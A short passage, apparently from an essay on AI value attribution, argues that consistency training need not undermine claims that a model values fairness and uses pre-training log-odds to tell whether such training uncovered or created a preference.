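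If a model trained for consistency passes these tests too, the fact that training produced the value is a weak reason to deny that the model has it. People also acquire values through upbringing and correction. On the predictive account of attribution, a model values fairness if "it values fairness" predicts its conduct across varied situations better than any simpler rule does. Philosophers who require a particular internal structure would want further evidence, but they would also want it for a model without consistency training.

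Training changes which model a claim describes. If an open model's log-odds favored the fair option before training, after correction for position and label, then consistency training may have uncovered an existing preference. If the log-odds were near zero, the training probably created one, perhaps arbitrarily. In that case, an audit of the trained model is not evidence about earlier versions, and the developer should be able to explain why the model now prefers that side.
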